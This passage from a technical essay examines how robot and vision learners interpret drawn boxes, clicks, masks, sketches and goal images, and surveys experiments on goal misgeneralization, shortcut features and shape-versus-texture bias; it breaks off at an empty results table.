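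The view that training fixes the goal is compatible with people's bias being either innate or learned, because an innate bias would play the same role as a network's architecture. The difference still matters to people who build robots. Two people who grew up learning similar nouns will often interpret a pointing finger the same way without having agreed to, but a robot won't have that background unless someone provides it.

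### One box and several targets

Yu and colleagues gave their system, Point-VLA, a great deal of training, and their experiments are the best test of how far training decides what a drawn box means. When they presented the system in December 2025, they claimed that the box fully determines the target. They removed the random shifting and the pasting one at a time, and also tried other forms of the instruction.

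Some of the box's meaning came from how the researchers prompted the model that labelled their recordings. They told it to box the object being grasped if the task was to pick something up, and the container receiving it if the task was to put something down. A person checked 50 of the resulting boxes and judged 46 correct. The robot therefore learned at least two uses for a box, and the short command determined which one applied.

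The tests used 30 trials per scene, with one or two scenes for each task. Each trial allowed two retries within 30 seconds, so a robot that first lifted the wrong egg and then the right one could apparently still score a success. One trial in 30 is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences are meaningless. Some of the published figures, such as 92.5%, don't match a whole number of successes out of 30 or 60, so the researchers must have counted or averaged in some other way, but the main gaps are far too big for this to matter.

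In the hardest test, the robot had to take an egg from a particular slot while someone moved the tray by up to 10 cm. The last column below gives the interpretation that best fits each variant's results.

| Variant | Egg from a shifted tray | Unfamiliar object | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% | 92.5% | Whatever is at this place relative to its surroundings |
| No random shifting of the boxed photograph | 20% | 95% | Whatever is at this place in the frame |
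| No pasting of other pictures into the box | 80% | 60% | The thing at this place, if it looks familiar |
| Box coordinates typed as text | 37% | Not reported | Mostly the place in the frame |
| Everything outside the box blacked out | 10% | Not reported | Something that looks like this, near this place in the frame |

In an ordinary recording, the box has the same position in the photograph as the target has in the live overhead view, so a network can succeed by sending the arm to that position and ignoring the tray. The random shifting breaks this link, so the network has to find the target by what surrounds it. Putting eggs into slots depended on the shifting as much as picking them up did. Without it, success on a moving tray fell from 76.6% to 15%.

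Without the pasting, success at placing unfamiliar objects also fell from 90% to 45%, but success at placing eggs in a moving tray barely fell.

The shifted tray shows that the full system has not memorized positions in the image. Yu and colleagues also conclude that it has learned "object-level grounding", but the egg and its slot move together, so the test can't separate "that egg" from "whatever is in that slot". Their training gives some reason to expect the slot, because it taught the network to rely less on what appeared inside the box. Swapping two visibly different eggs after drawing the box could settle the question. Yu and colleagues do list movement of the target among the conditions that can limit the system.

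The failures also have more than one possible explanation. In a full tray of sixteen eggs, a robot that picked at random and never tried the same egg twice would find the right one within three attempts in 3/16 of trials, or about 19%, very close to the 20% that the system scored without random shifting. A robot that always went to the old position would also succeed occasionally, when the tray had barely moved. A record of which eggs the robot took would show which explanation is right. If it was aiming at a place in the frame, it should have taken the egg one column to the left of the target after the tray moved one column to the right.

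While the tray stood still, typing the box's coordinates into the command succeeded 70% of the time, against 86.7% for drawing the box. Once the tray moved, the rates were 37% and 80%. Yu and colleagues describe the two forms as containing identical spatial information, and argue that the format made the difference. That seems doubtful, because four numbers identify a rectangle in the frame, whereas a box drawn on the first photograph also shows which slot was inside it and what lay around it. The numbers provide as much information only if the robot also has the original photograph.

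Blacking out everything outside the box removed those surroundings. Yu and colleagues report that this led the robot to confuse similar objects, as we'd expect of a system that searches a tray of eggs for one with a matching appearance. Yet this variant placed a cup correctly in 77% of trials on a bare table, where every patch looks the same. The position of the visible patch within the black image must have helped. Interleave-VLA, a rival system that receives a cut-out picture of the target without its location, had a success rate of 86.7% with unfamiliar objects but only 26.7% on the bare table.

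The base model also mattered. With the same kind of box and the same two-armed robot, success at picking from a cluttered table was 94.3% with one pretrained model and 63.3% with its predecessor. The box therefore fully determines the target only if the training is held fixed. With this network, these recordings and both ways of altering the photographs, changing the box changes what the robot picks up. But if the random shifting is left out of training, the same box gives the robot a different target.

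### What the robot does and what the user meant

The obvious objection is that a learner's training explains what it does with an instruction, not what the instruction meant. Without random shifting, the robot goes to a place in the frame and takes whatever egg is there. If its training fixes the goal, the robot has done exactly what the box specified. But Yu and colleagues counted those trials as failures, and they were surely right to do so.

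There is a partial answer for systems with an explicit test of success. Colas and colleagues distinguish the function that defines what counts as achieving a goal from the policy that determines how to achieve it, and hold that both give the goal its meaning. A planner can fail its own test, for example by dropping the mug on the way, so the view allows for some mistakes, but it doesn't allow for the test itself to be mistaken. The Meta-World planner could score quite well by its own measure even though it left the object behind while matching the pose of the arm. A robot that learned by imitation, like Point-VLA, has no separate test to fail.

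The simplest reply is to accept the objection and limit the claim. Training explains C, the learner's choice among the readings, but not which reading the user wanted. The experiments follow this division. Yu and colleagues decided in advance which egg was correct, and Park and colleagues decided which observations show the same goal. People set the standard in both cases, and training only determined how well the machine met it.

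A bolder reply applies the same account to the user. Her own training, including the nouns she learned as a toddler, left her disposed to accept some results and reject others. Her box means what she would accept, and the robot makes a mistake when its training has given it a different reading. This explains why taking the wrong egg is an error. But because the reply relies on dispositions, it still has to explain why lemons are wrong for the tired user who regularly accepts them at dusk. It helps somewhat that she would probably agree the next morning that she had made a mistake.

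The bolder reply also gives an engineer something to measure. Two learners with different training histories can agree on every egg in a stationary tray and disagree once the tray moves, so testing the robot only on familiar layouts won't show whether it interprets the goal as the user does.

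## What points, boxes, masks, sketches and goal images each leave open

A user whose red box leaves eight readings open might try to rule some out by tracing the mug's outline or supplying a photograph of the mug beside her laptop. Extra detail clearly helped the robot built by Yu and colleagues, which did much worse when they blacked out everything outside the box. Goodman's argument, however, suggests that it may not help the user, because the learner could take each added detail to be the point of the picture.

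A fuller picture narrows the goal for a learner that takes all of it literally, but widens the choice for a learner that has to work out which parts to ignore. The queries of Vélez García and colleagues show both effects. Each query specifies which coordinates count, so going from ten coordinates to eleven raises the number of possible queries from 1,023 to 2,047. The strictest query now requires a match on all eleven, so fewer states satisfy it.

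### Points

A click picks out a single place in the image. If a user clicks on a mug's handle, she may want the handle, the mug, or the mug with its coffee. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Segment Anything* when they built the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which takes a click or a box and returns a mask. They give the example of a click on a shirt, which could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. They required only that the mask be *valid*, meaning a reasonable mask of at least one of the things the click could indicate.

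With a single output, the model averaged the valid masks. Suppose that for clicks on mug handles, annotators labelled the whole mug 60% of the time and the handle alone 40%. A network that outputs one probability per pixel minimizes a standard cross-entropy loss by giving the handle 1 and the rest of the mug 0.6. The result is a solid handle on a faint mug, which matches neither label.

So Mintun and colleagues had SAM return three masks. If ℓ(m, m\*) measures how badly a mask m matches the labelled mask m\*, the loss for a single click is

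min{ ℓ(m₁, m\*), ℓ(m₂, m\*), ℓ(m₃, m\*) }.

If the label is the handle and the three losses are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5, training adjusts the network only to improve the second mask. The first output isn't penalized for masking the whole mug, so the outputs can specialize. Three outputs were enough for most cases because nested objects rarely have more than three levels (whole, part and subpart).

SAM also has to put one of the masks first. It ranks them by an estimate of their *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area a mask shares with the object it covers, divided by the area the two cover together. This estimates how cleanly a mask fits some object, which may not be the object the user wanted. SAM's top-ranked mask beat the best earlier program on 16 of 23 image collections. When the researchers instead picked whichever of the three masks best matched the label, SAM won on all 23, so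 the wanted mask was evidently often among the three when SAM had ranked another one first.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning*, also conclude that SAM finds the most probable contour around the click, whatever the user intended. When they wanted the skin of a face without the hair, a click near the edge of the face could produce a mask that included hair, and even SAM's mask of the whole face included it. Moving the click slightly could also change which object SAM selected.

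A click can have more plausible meanings than the three masks SAM offers. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (Mazurowski, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a click on the dead tissue inside a brain tumour. The user might want the dead tissue, the whole tumour, one hemisphere, the brain or the entire head. A surgeon measuring the tumour and a technician separating brain from skull could click on the same pixel. Across 28 medical tasks, boxes gave clearly better masks than clicks. Taking the best of SAM's three masks helped only moderately, and the improvement varied greatly between datasets.

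Choosing among nested masks settles how much of the scene the user means, such as the handle, the mug, or the mug with its contents. It doesn't settle whether the robot should follow the mug if somebody moves it, or whether another mug would do. SAM receives a click or a box as coordinates rather than as a line painted on the photograph, so the image contains no red line that could lead a learner to conclude that the user wants whatever stands in a red box.

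### Boxes and masks

A box shows roughly how big the target is. If people draw boxes tightly, a box around a whole mug rules out the handle as the target, since someone who wanted the handle would have drawn a smaller box. How much a system can infer from a box's size depends on its training. Mintun and colleagues randomly moved the edges of their training boxes, typically by about a tenth of the box's width or height, so that SAM could handle loosely drawn boxes. A system that tolerates loose boxes can't rely as much on their exact size.

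In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one policy that differed only in whether they received a text instruction, a point or a box. They tested these versions on a real robot in four tasks: throwing away rubbish, fetching a drink, pressing a button and pouring water. Each scene contained distractors that shared the target's shape or texture. The score combined completed stages with speed. Averaged over the tasks, it was 49% for text, 72% for points and 91% for boxes, although the researchers tested the text version only on objects from its training.

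They say boxes beat points partly because a box shows the object's extent, which helps the robot decide how wide to open its gripper. The results on individual tasks support this, since boxes lead by 28 percentage points at pouring water but by only 11 at pressing buttons, where there is nothing to grip. So a good part of the gap probably comes from handling the object rather than identifying it.

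A mask shows the target's extent exactly, but it doesn't show what the robot should do with the target. *RoboMP-DINOv2* deals with this by using the order of the masks. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) describes a network that receives several masks in a fixed sequence, where each position has its own learned code. Demonstrations teach the network whether the mask in a given position shows an object to move, a tool, a container or a goal. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), the user clicks on two pixels, u₁ and u₂, and a separate task code determines their meaning. For grouping, the robot pushes the object at u₁ towards the object at u₂. For singulation, which means separating an object from its neighbours, u₁ still marks the object to push, but u₂ serves only to set the direction of the push,

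(u₂ − u₁) / ‖u₂ − u₁‖,

and whatever lies at u₂ makes no difference. In the running example, the word "fetch" does the work of the task code.

A mask still leaves open which mug the user would accept. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, found that robot models tend to treat "my cup" as "a cup". Their remedy starts from about five photographs of the user's own cup. A detector finds every cup in the scene, each photograph votes for the cup it most resembles, and the program tints the winner red. Tracking software keeps the tint on the same cup as things move. The program then changes the instruction from "my cup" to "the red cup". Four simulated tasks with one robot gave the following average success rates:

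| What the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| The personal instruction, with no mark | 22% |
| Points, arrows or numbered markers | 28–36% |
| Tinted mask with the changed instruction | 83.5% |

Lee and colleagues explain the gap by saying that points and arrows indicate *where* to act at a given moment, while a personal request depends on *which* object is meant, and that must stay fixed throughout the task. This may be part of the explanation, but they used an already trained policy without teaching it any marks. It had presumably learned to follow phrases like "the red cup" and had no comparable training with dots. An arrow means something only to those who know the convention, as in the drawn language of Li and colleagues, so these results don't establish how the formats would compare for a robot that had learned all of them.

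The tint also adds an ambiguity that the original photograph didn't have. The robot looks for something red to find the right cup, so it could choose a cup that is actually red instead. Because the photographs identify the cup by its appearance, the robot can't use them to tell it from an identical one.

### Photographs of a place or a thing

Suppose the user supplies a photograph of the result she wants, with her mug beside her laptop. The photograph doesn't show where the mug is now, so the robot can't take the goal to mean "that spot on the table", and bringing only the handle wouldn't match the picture. But the photograph also shows the evening light, a pile of letters and a half-open drawer. If it is the last frame of a recording, it probably shows the robot's arm as well. Researchers call such a goal *over-specified* because, taken literally, it includes many things the user doesn't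 care about.

In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) found that a policy trained with photographs of finished scenes as goals often kept picking things up and putting them down after the scene was close enough. It did this in 40% of trials that required knocking something over and 33% of trials that required moving one object near another. A policy given the same goals in words never did it on either task. Some of the extra attempts undid the robot's progress or knocked things off the table.

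A photograph can also show too little of what matters. In earlier work on image navigation, researchers often took the goal image at a random place in a building, so it might show nothing but a wall. They also used the robot's own kind of camera at the robot's height, and counted a run as successful if the robot reached the place where the camera had stood. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets stricter requirements. The image must centre on one object but can come from any camera a person might use, and the robot must go to the object rather than the photographer's position.

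They put numbers on "shows one object clearly" for simulated homes. At least 70% of the object's observable surface had to be visible, and the share of the frame that the object filled had to satisfy

share > 0.0232 · A + 0.02,

where A is the object's observable surface area. If A is 5 square metres, the object needs to fill only about 14% of the frame. The average chair had 178 candidate images, of which 17 passed, and nearly a third of the objects in the training homes had none that passed.

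An image can meet this standard and still be mostly background. The background is sometimes useful because, as Krantz and colleagues point out, a toilet may look so ordinary that only its surroundings identify it. The bathroom tiles may be the best evidence for a robot that has to find this particular toilet, but they are a distraction for one that has to find any toilet, so no crop of the image suits both goals.

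The image also doesn't show whether the robot should find that particular bed or any bed. Under this benchmark's rules, a robot that stops at a different bed has failed, but the same photograph could illustrate "find a bed" just as well.

### Sketches

A sketch lets the user leave things out. Sundaresan and colleagues trained a second policy, RT-Sketch, to work from drawings of the finished scene. Drawing tens of thousands of these by hand was impractical, so they sketched 500 robot scenes and used them to adapt a network that turns photographs into line drawings. Part of the network's training used five people's drawings of each photograph, and the researchers penalized its output only for its distance from the closest one. This rule is much like SAM's and exists for the same reason, which is that averaging several right answers would give a wrong one. They then used the network to turn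 the last frames of 80,000 recordings into sketches.

The RT-Sketch experiments covered six skills, such as opening a drawer and moving one object near another. In simple scenes, RT-Sketch did about as well as policies that received words or photographs, except when the task was to stand a can upright. Both picture-based policies tended to put the can in the right place but leave it on its side. The picture showed the can standing, but the policies didn't use that information. The policy that received words stood the can up without regard to where it belonged.

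The difference between sketches and photographs was largest when the researchers added five to nine unrelated objects to the scene. Viewers of the recordings rated RT-Sketch 1.63 times as high as the goal-image policy for putting things in the right place, and 1.5 times as high for doing the right task. The goal-image policy retried excessively in 67% of these trials, compared with 13% for RT-Sketch.

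Sketches may work better because they show less, or because RT-Sketch learned from more varied goal images. Sundaresan and colleagues trained the goal-image policy only on photographs, but trained RT-Sketch on a mixture of line drawings, coloured drawings, edge maps and the original photographs. Training on the same goal at several levels of detail encourages a policy to ignore detail, whatever format the user later chooses. Giving RT-Sketch photographs as goals in the cluttered scenes would help to separate the two explanations.

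More detail in the drawing helped only up to a point. When people drew freehand beside a reference picture, the robot's average error in moving one object near another was 7.2 pixels. When they traced over the image, the error fell to 3.5 pixels, because tracing made the positions in the drawing more accurate, which mattered for the task. Adding colour barely reduced the error further, because colour mostly didn't matter for the task.

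An uncoloured sketch of the mug beside the laptop rules out the reading "any yellow thing" and, unless her mug has an unusual shape, "that individual mug" too. In one cluttered trial, a drawn fruit could stand for any of several fruits on the counter, which Sundaresan and colleagues count as an advantage. It helps a user who would be happy with any fruit, but someone who wanted the pear would have to draw more carefully or say so.

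The blank parts of a sketch are also ambiguous. Sundaresan and colleagues assume that a sketch may omit whatever is irrelevant to the task, so their robot should leave undrawn objects alone. But a user who wants the desk cleared would draw an empty desk, and under this assumption the robot would leave everything on it.

### A photograph with a mask

Combining a photograph with a mask should show the learner the target's full appearance while marking the rest as background. *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) tested this in the video game Minecraft. The agent receives a picture with a mask marking the target, such as a cow, and a code for the action (mine, hunt or place a block). The picture comes from a different Minecraft world than the agent's, and the target starts out of view.

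During training, the program paired each of 1,160 human demonstrations with masked pictures of the same kind of target from other worlds, picking a new picture each time. The terrain, distance and camera angle in the goal picture were therefore unrelated to the demonstration. The agent also learned to predict whether and where the target appeared in its current view, and whether to search, approach or interact.

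Seo and Yoon gave each agent 200 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success only if the agent disturbed nothing of the wrong kind. They trained all the agents below on the same demonstrations.

| How the agent received its goal | Mine | Hunt | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (JARVIS-VLA) | 8% | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Video of a person doing the task (GROOT) | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Mask on the agent's current view (ROCKET-2) | 5% | 20% | 1.5% |
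| Masked picture from another world (ROCKET-2) | 23.5% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| Masked picture from another world (Attacca) | 39% | 47.5% | 47% |

The two ROCKET-2 rows give the cleanest comparison of formats because they use the same agent. A mask on the current view is useless until the target comes into view, which explains the low scores for mining and placing. The format did much better for hunting because animals often wander into view. The text and video rows come from different agents, so they are weak evidence about the formats. STEVE-1, which accepts both text and video, never scored above 5.5% with either.

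ROCKET-2's failures show that a mask doesn't always keep the background out of the goal. Its designers trained it with goal pictures from the same world as each demonstration, so it could succeed by moving until its own view matched the picture. When Seo and Yoon gave it a picture of a diamond taken from far away, the agent walked up to the diamond, then backed away until its view looked like the picture, and stopped. This corresponds to the reading in the running example that had seemed the most far-fetched of the eight, that the user wants a camera view that looks like this one. Over two such scenarios, ROCKET-2 succeeded 75% of the time with close-up pictures from the same world, 24% with distant ones and 30% with pictures from another world. Attacca succeeded 89%, 89% and 81% of the time, respectively.

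Seo and Yoon attribute Attacca's steadiness to its training with pictures from other worlds, since matching the view could never have led it to the target. This is plausible, but Attacca also makes extra predictions that ROCKET-2 doesn't. When Seo and Yoon tested the system with parts removed, they always kept the pictures from other worlds, so their experiments don't show how much those pictures contribute.

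The same training also limits what a user can ask for. If the picture always shows a different cow from the one the agent must find, it can only mean "one of these", so a user couldn't send Attacca after her own cow or to a particular spot. What counts as "one of these" depends on the researchers' list of categories, which makes colour part of the goal for sheep by treating four colours as four separate kinds. The picture can't express a number either, so when the agent had to mine three diamond ores in one longer test, a separate program kept the count.

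The formats compare as follows for a user who wants her mug. A reading counts as removed if it conflicts with what the format shows in normal use.

| Format | Readings it removes | Readings it leaves open | Readings it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, sent as coordinates | Whatever stands in a red box | That spot, that mug, any mug, any yellow thing, the handle, the mug with its contents, a similar camera view | – |
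| Box drawn on the image | The handle, if people draw tightly | The other seven | – |
| Tinted mask | The handle, whatever stands in a red box | That spot, that mug, any mug, any yellow thing, the mug with its contents, a similar camera view | Any red thing |
| Photograph of the mug where it stands | The handle, whatever stands in a red box | That spot, that mug, any mug, any yellow thing, the mug with its contents, a similar camera view | The place where the photographer stood |
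| Photograph of the wanted result | That spot, the handle, whatever stands in a red box | That mug, any mug, any yellow thing, the mug with its contents, a similar camera view | The same light, clutter or arm position |
| Uncoloured sketch of the wanted result | That spot, that mug (unless its shape is unusual), any yellow thing, the handle, whatever stands in a red box | Any mug, the mug with its contents, a view with a similar layout | Anything with that outline, a desk without the undrawn objects |
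| Masked picture of a similar mug elsewhere | That spot, that mug, the handle, whatever stands in a red box, a similar camera view (if training ruled it out) | Any mug, any yellow thing, the mug with its contents | Only mugs of that colour or model |

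## Whether we can predict which feature a learner will take

Almost every way of marking the mug leaves open whether the user wants any mug or any yellow thing. If a robot has been trained only on yellow mugs, its builder would like to know beforehand what the robot will do when it encounters a blue mug and a lemon.

Which feature a learner takes depends partly on chance. Before training, a program fills the network with random numbers, and it often generates the practice levels randomly too. A *random seed* is the number that determines these draws, so two training runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. If every seed leads to the same feature, a builder can rely on that result. If 70% of seeds lead to one feature and 30% to another, a builder can predict about how many of a thousand robots will learn each, but not which one a single robot will learn.

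### Coins and yellow lines

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments on goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

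An agent that runs to the end of a level will also collect some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Collecting a coin is therefore weak evidence that an agent was trying to get it.

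When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But some tasks need more variation. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

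Another maze experiment is closer to the choice between a mug and a lemon. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. They report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds.

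This looks like a rule that agents favour colour over shape, but ten seeds is a small sample. If a quarter of all seeds produced agents that preferred the line, all ten agents would still prefer the gem about 6% of the time.

### The same training with a different seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents chose one feature over the other. They first noticed that the agent in the original maze saw a copy of the picture shrunk to 64 pixels wide, which erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many trials, the agent therefore couldn't see the red line it seemed to reject.

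They built a smaller maze in which both objects stayed visible, with pure colours and no dead ends. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. For most conditions, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object can step on the other along the way, so they also tested an agent in levels with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. Reaching an object first in 80% of levels therefore counts as a full preference for it, and 50% as no preference. They measured competence by the number of steps to either object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

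Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before. Several had no preference but still navigated well. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so the objects look like this to the agent:

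| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Bright | Bright |
| Yellow gem | Bright | Bright |
| Red line | Bright | Dark |
| Green line | Dark | Bright |

An agent can find a yellow line by using the red channel alone or the green channel alone. In the red channel, a green line hardly shows up and the gem stands out, while in the green channel a red line hardly shows up. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of channel is arbitrary. The maze's background textures may bias this choice, since they contain the three colours in unequal amounts. On plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

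To test the explanation, the researchers offered the agents a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The researchers then used each agent's preference for green over red lines to predict its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The fit had an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The agents' apparent choice between colour and shape therefore largely reflected which channel they preferred.

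The remaining 44% needs another explanation. The yellow gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses this channel must choose between them on other grounds. It may choose by shape, but that doesn't fit well with the results from 100 more agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. A yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in the red channel, yet these agents split about evenly between them instead of favouring the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected the single channel to remove the problem, and they leave the result unexplained.

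They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and gave them 11 different pairs of objects to choose from. One pair was a white gem, which had the training colour, and a yellow line, which had the training shape. If agents favour colour over shape, they should prefer the gem. Only one of the 512, Agent-439, strongly preferred it and navigated well. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of not seeing one.

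These are small networks in a tiny maze, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully. Still, a test of a deployed model is evidence about that particular network. If the company retrains it on the same data with a new seed, somebody has to repeat the test.

### The case for simple features

In other experiments, the learner's choice has been much more regular. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made several features perfectly correlated in the training images. In one version, each of three classes had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these features was enough to classify the training images. The test images mixed the features. A network that goes purely by colour scores 100% on them when graded by colour and 33.3%, the chance level, when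 graded by shape.

Three quite different kinds of network all scored near 100% for colour, and the ranking of features changed little over ten seeds. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, the networks relied on size. They explain the ranking by how short a description each feature needs. Far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one.

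This is compatible with the maze results. Most maze agents detected the goal by colour, but they differed in which part of the colour they used. A builder could therefore correctly predict, for every seed, that the robot will go by colour and still not know whether it will fetch a red thing or a green thing.

Langosco and colleagues likewise expected agents to adopt goals that use simpler features, or that bring success more often than the intended goal. In one of their experiments, an agent in a maze earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, even though half of them were useless.

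*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks sometimes rely on a feature that is easier to pick up (higher *availability*) even when another better indicates the right answer (higher *predictivity*). *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a way to calculate availability from the mathematics of how networks learn. In images of digits with a patch added, a larger patch made the misleading feature more available. But the researchers had already identified the misleading features by hand, so this is better evidence that the method can explain past choices than that it can predict new ones.

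### Texture and shape

The best-known preference in image classifiers is for texture. Researchers measure it with *cue-conflict* images, which combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic shape-bias figures as 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. A builder might conclude that a robot using such a network would look for anything glazed like the mug.

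More recent papers dispute the measurement. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. Participants in the original study also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raises a model's shape score, even though the object's shape stays the same.

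Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 98% and 76%, respectively. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, used cleaner images of each feature and measured ResNet-50's texture preference at 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

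These newer tests are better at showing which features a network can use. They show less about which feature it follows when two conflict, because they remove features or present them separately. The robot facing a blue mug and a lemon must choose between conflicting features, so the older test, though flawed, is closer to its situation.

Training data also change the preference. Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different collections and found that it relied most on shape for everyday photographs, but depended more on colour for medical images and on texture for aerial and satellite images. A builder therefore can't predict the preference from the architecture alone.

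### Whether larger pretrained models choose as people do

Models trained on huge collections of pictures and text come closer to people in the features they use. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled the pieces of each picture, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, kept 76% of its accuracy, the same as people. A plain vision transformer with the same number of parameters kept 64%, so the difference probably comes from training rather than size. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifted them markedly from texture towards shape. But models can develop a shape preference without captions. Kim and colleagues found a consistent one both in CLIP-style models and in DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

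The resemblance to people is weaker in conflict tests. Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that answer questions about pictures, and those that followed the instructions chose shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Changing only the wording of the question raised one model's rate of choosing shape from 49% to 72%. A deployed model's score holds for a particular prompt, and a developer who rewrites the robot's standing instructions may change which feature it follows.

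*The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on a task much like the ones psychologists use to study children's shape bias. Each model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. On average, the models moderately favored shape, and did so more when they saw pictures than when they read descriptions. The yellow-line agents usually made the opposite choice.

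But the size and even the direction of the effect varied. When Allen and colleagues asked which object was the odd one out, Claude preferred shape more strongly when given descriptions than when given pictures. Gemini 1.5 behaved differently with three objects than with four or more, and the researchers could find no reason for the difference. If a description mentioned colour first, the models gave colour more weight. Current models are much more capable than these, and their scores may well differ. But if such small changes to the task affect a current model too, its average preference for shape would still be a poor guide to how it handles a particular request.

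### Robots trained on the same demonstrations

Many robots now contain a large pretrained model, but in tests where the requested object isn't in its usual place, they mostly don't inherit that model's more human choices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six robot models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

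Several other studies support the same conclusion. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and a robot model still grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the researchers asked for a visible object other than the scene's original target, but every policy they evaluated mostly picked up the original target. *ManipScope* (2026) examined twelve trained models on a scene with coloured blocks. When the instruction named a different block, LingBot-VA followed the colour in all ten test states and π0.5 did so in six, while most of the others followed the layout.

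We can therefore predict fairly safely that robots trained on fixed layouts will favour place over object, as CoinRun would have suggested. It is harder to predict which place they will favour. When Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, three models went to where the scene's original target had been, while π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes. The first group had tied the place to the scene, and the second to the object's name.

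Two readings can also compete inside one network. In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm directly or through the parts of the network that process the image. Under a stricter count, the unaltered robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route through the image, the number fell to 0, and when they blocked the direct route, it rose to 64. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (the robot reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes), so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

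A single robot may not always rely on the same feature. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained one policy on two kinds of scene. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, the policy followed it in 98% of trials. In scenes where the layout also identified the task, the policy followed the instruction in 0% of trials when the two conflicted. A feature can also perfectly predict the goal in training without affecting what the robot does. When Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag that indicated the task in every frame of further training, the robot never learned to use it, apparently because the instruction already fitted the data.

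Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of models in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained several robot models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. They counted a shortcut when the robot attempted the task filmed from that angle in training instead of the one in the instruction. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three seeds for the largest difference in angle.

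| Model | Shortcuts | Correct task completed |
|---|---|---|
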